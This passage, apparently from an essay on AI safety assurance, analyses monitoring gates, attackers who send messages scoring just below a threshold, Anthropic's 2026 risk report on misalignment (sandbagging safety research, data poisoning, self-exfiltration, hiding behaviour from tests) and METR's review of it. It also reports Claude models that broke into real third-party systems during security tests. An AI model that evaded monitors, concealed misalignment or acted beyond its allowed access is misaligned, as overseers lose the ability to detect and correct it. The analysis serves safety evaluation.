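Office assistants are easier to test than flight computers because a company can run thousands of copies in a simulated office. Running three million episodes might be feasible. But the result applies to real work only if the simulated customers and attackers behave like the real ones, and a person or a program has to judge correctly whether each episode did harm.

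### Attackers, updates and recalibration

Suppose 1% of a company's recorded episodes contain an attack, every attack succeeds, and nothing else goes wrong. The rate of harm is 1%, so the company meets a budget of 5% without a gate. But this calibration depends on the share of episodes that contain an attack, which attackers control. If they notice that there is no gate and send enough messages to affect 30% of episodes, 30% will be harmful.

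Rahman and colleagues partly solve this by calibrating only on attacked fields. The guarantee then doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it still assumes that new attacks resemble old ones. An attacker who finds a message that scores just below the threshold can send it to the assistant every day.

Updating the agent causes a similar problem, since a new model may choose different actions from those in the records. Even changing the gate can invalidate the records. Yu and colleagues prove that replaying records gives the right answer if the gate's only intervention is to stop the episode. If the gate instead sends the agent a warning or an instruction to retry, the agent may do something that the records don't contain.

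A company can recalibrate after a planned update if it keeps the old version running until it has enough records from the new one. At 1,000 episodes a day, collecting the 999 records needed for a budget of 1 in 1,000 would take about a day. But CARB needs episodes recorded without a gate. For an agent like Qwen3, about 111 of 492 such episodes would be harmful, so the company would have to collect them in a sandbox, where the mix of work and attacks may differ from the mix in real use.

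When episodes change gradually, a company can give more weight to records that resemble current ones, as Opoku and Banahene propose. This leaves less usable data. If only 50 of 1,000 records resemble current episodes and the others get almost no weight, the company effectively has 50 records, too few to certify a budget below about 2%.

Kotte tested a method that adjusts the threshold after each answer. When the data changed gradually, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 cases and the adaptive one in 1. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data and the target error rate was 10%, so no method could have met it without withholding at least a third of the answers.

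A more cautious monitor, which withholds any answer it can't certify, met the target in all 16 cases, but it needs feedback on whether the withheld answers were correct. Kotte proves that if feedback covers only released answers, and the data can change in any way, no method that ever releases an answer can guarantee the target. The office assistant usually has no feedback on withheld actions, because after the gate stops an email, nobody finds out whether sending it would have done harm.

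Recalibration therefore works well for planned updates and slow changes in customers' behaviour, but poorly against attackers. An attacker can change tactics as soon as the company sets a new threshold, and the company finds out only when the new tactics cause harm or a sandbox test happens to include them.

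## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and its outside review

An AI agent that writes software and runs experiments for its developer could do far more damage than the office assistant, for example by sabotaging safety research on later models. No company has records of such episodes for calibrating a gate, or a world model that covers them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead vouches for its agents with a written argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers its models as of July 15.

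Engineers call this kind of document a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It divides one main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence such as a test result. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write them.

### What Anthropic claimed

The longest argument in the report is about misalignment. Roughly, a model is misaligned when its processing includes something that could affect its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count, so this part of the report wouldn't cover an assistant that accidentally emailed Alice's record to the wrong person.

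Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include holding back effort on safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, copying itself outside the company, and undermining decisions in a major government. The analysis covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses internally.

Anthropic concluded that the risk is "low". The first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), had called it "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes the move from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its individual claims still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

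By risk, Anthropic means the expected total of catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. For each form of misalignment, this is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic worded its main claims as judgements, without numbers:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
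| Expected harm from misalignment already known about | Low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations | Low |
| Safeguards would limit harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would limit harm from unknown, widespread misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The list of threats is sufficient | Yes |
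| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | Low |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the last row alone prevents the total from being "very low". He agrees with the overall rating but disputes several steps. He doubts that ruling out eight threats rules out the rest, since Anthropic chose the list and then prepared for what was on it.

He also objects to the claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. If such misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, the monitoring has already failed, so it is less likely to work later. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the safeguards normally stop 90% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.2% of the full harm. If the safeguards stop only 20% when the misalignment has gone unnoticed, the expected harm is 1.6%, eight times as much.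 Anthropic allows for part of this by saying "somewhat likely", but it gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how much.

### Evidence that depends on the models not hiding anything

Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely:

- It has not seen such misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the misbehaviour was easy to see.
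- It thinks its actual training methods were unlikely to produce the problem.
- Its alignment assessment, a large set of tests of how a model behaves, found no sign of it.

Most of this is evidence only if a misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment. The report therefore begins with covert capabilities, a model's ability to undermine the checks people use to evaluate and control it. Anthropic's main evidence about these capabilities is that its models do badly on tests of reasoning or acting without leaving visible signs.

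We can illustrate this claim's effect on the rest with made-up numbers. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and the tests would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the model can hide well enough that the tests would catch it only 20% of the time, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

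Recent incidents give some reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a problem quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in July. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator.

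Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but four known cases are too few to measure what share of incidents the scan catches. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### What METR agreed with, and what it didn't

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

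The outside reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Given these doubts about the models' motives and the monitoring, the main remaining reassurance was that the models probably couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan.

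That is a good reason to think the July models were safe, and it holds regardless of what a model is trying to do. But it weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A safety case that depends on limited capabilities therefore needs renewing more and more often.

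METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before. In its March review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that this model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, but would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

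Anyone can check the 2020 census system against its published code and settings, but readers of the risk report can't see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for keeping some details private, since a full account of its monitoring would help someone trying to evade it. But in this case, leaving out the evidence made the safeguards look better than the reviewers thought they were.

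The October review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply, but it has given METR more access. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026). Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, but it can still remove confidential information. In METR's November assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other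 developers move faster.

### Putting numbers on a safety case

Suppose the office assistant's company makes four claims: its address list is correct, every record has the right label, the mail program checks every email, and the assistant has no other way to send data. The company concludes that no customer record will reach the wrong person. This conclusion depends on all four claims, and the company is 95% sure of each.

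Say there are 100 equally likely ways the facts could turn out, and each of the four claims is false in five of them. If no two claims are false in the same case, at least one is false in 20 cases, so the company can be sure of the conclusion in only 80. This is the union bound again, applied to doubts about an argument.

If the errors are independent, all four claims hold with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. If the errors always occur together, the probability is 95%. A false claim doesn't always lead to a leak, so 80% is a lower bound on the probability of no leak. But to guarantee 99.9% this way, the company would have to be 99.975% sure of each claim, and few people could justify that much confidence in an address list.

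The calculation is different for safeguards that back one another up. If any one of four safeguards would prevent the harm, and each fails 5% of the time, all four fail together in 1 case in 160,000 when the failures are independent, but in up to 1 in 20 when they have a common cause. Anthropic's arguments about hidden misalignment support one another in a similar way, and a model that could hide its behaviour would weaken several of them at once.

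In a 2025 paper, *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a real argument that a model lacks the ability to help much with cyberattacks. They proposed having a panel of language models estimate the confidence in each basic claim using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. They found the numbers hard to establish, but thought that producing them could improve the argument. This seems right, because someone who has to choose between 95% and 99% has to ask what could make the claim false.

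The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the model itself. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve a program that estimates how the model behaves.
3. Give the program a description of the inputs the model will face, and have it estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
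4. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

Testing can't confirm that a risk is very small without an enormous number of trials. This method could in principle estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has ever seen, which would give a safety case a justified estimate of the risk. But ARC has not yet built the whole system, and the estimate would depend on the description of the inputs, which attackers can make inaccurate.

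### Who decides what is low enough

Aviation regulators set the acceptable risk as a number. For large airliners, US and European guidance says that any catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, this figure is based on a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them.

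This works much like a risk budget, with a past accident rate as the baseline. But for software, regulators set requirements for the development process, which are stricter for more critical software. They don't ask manufacturers to prove a failure rate, because nobody knows how to establish one that small. So for the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI agent, aviation also relies on evidence about how people built and checked it.

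The levels that different organizations use are hard to compare, because they measure different things:

| Who sets the level | Level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulators | About 1 in a billion | Probability of one catastrophic failure condition per flight hour |
| Office assistant's company | 1 in 1,000 | Probability of a misdirected record per episode |
| Anthropic, for misalignment | "Low" | Expected total harm from the models covered |
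| Anthropic, for automated research | Roughly a doubling | Pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI assistance |

At 1,000 episodes a day, the office assistant's budget would allow about one misdirected record daily. Anthropic's measure of misalignment risk is a total, so it accounts for the amount of use. However, "low" has no unit, so no future event could show that the true risk was higher. The threshold for automated research is at least partly measurable, but it concerns the speed of progress and does not limit harm.

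Anthropic sets these levels, judges whether it has met them, and can change them. Between its February and August risk reports, it revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models.

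Anthropic also decides what happens when a threshold is crossed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the latest version of its safety policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it also lets a company relax a limit just when keeping it would be expensive. The Census Bureau's committee could also raise its privacy budget, but Title 13 still required confidentiality.

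An insurer could set a risk level from outside the company. It would measure risk as the expected cost of claims per policy per year, and could raise the premium or refuse cover if an agent leaked too many records. Insurance suits the office assistant well, because leaks are common enough to price and a policy can cover most of the loss. It suits catastrophes badly, because a policy pays only up to a fixed maximum and the insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that.
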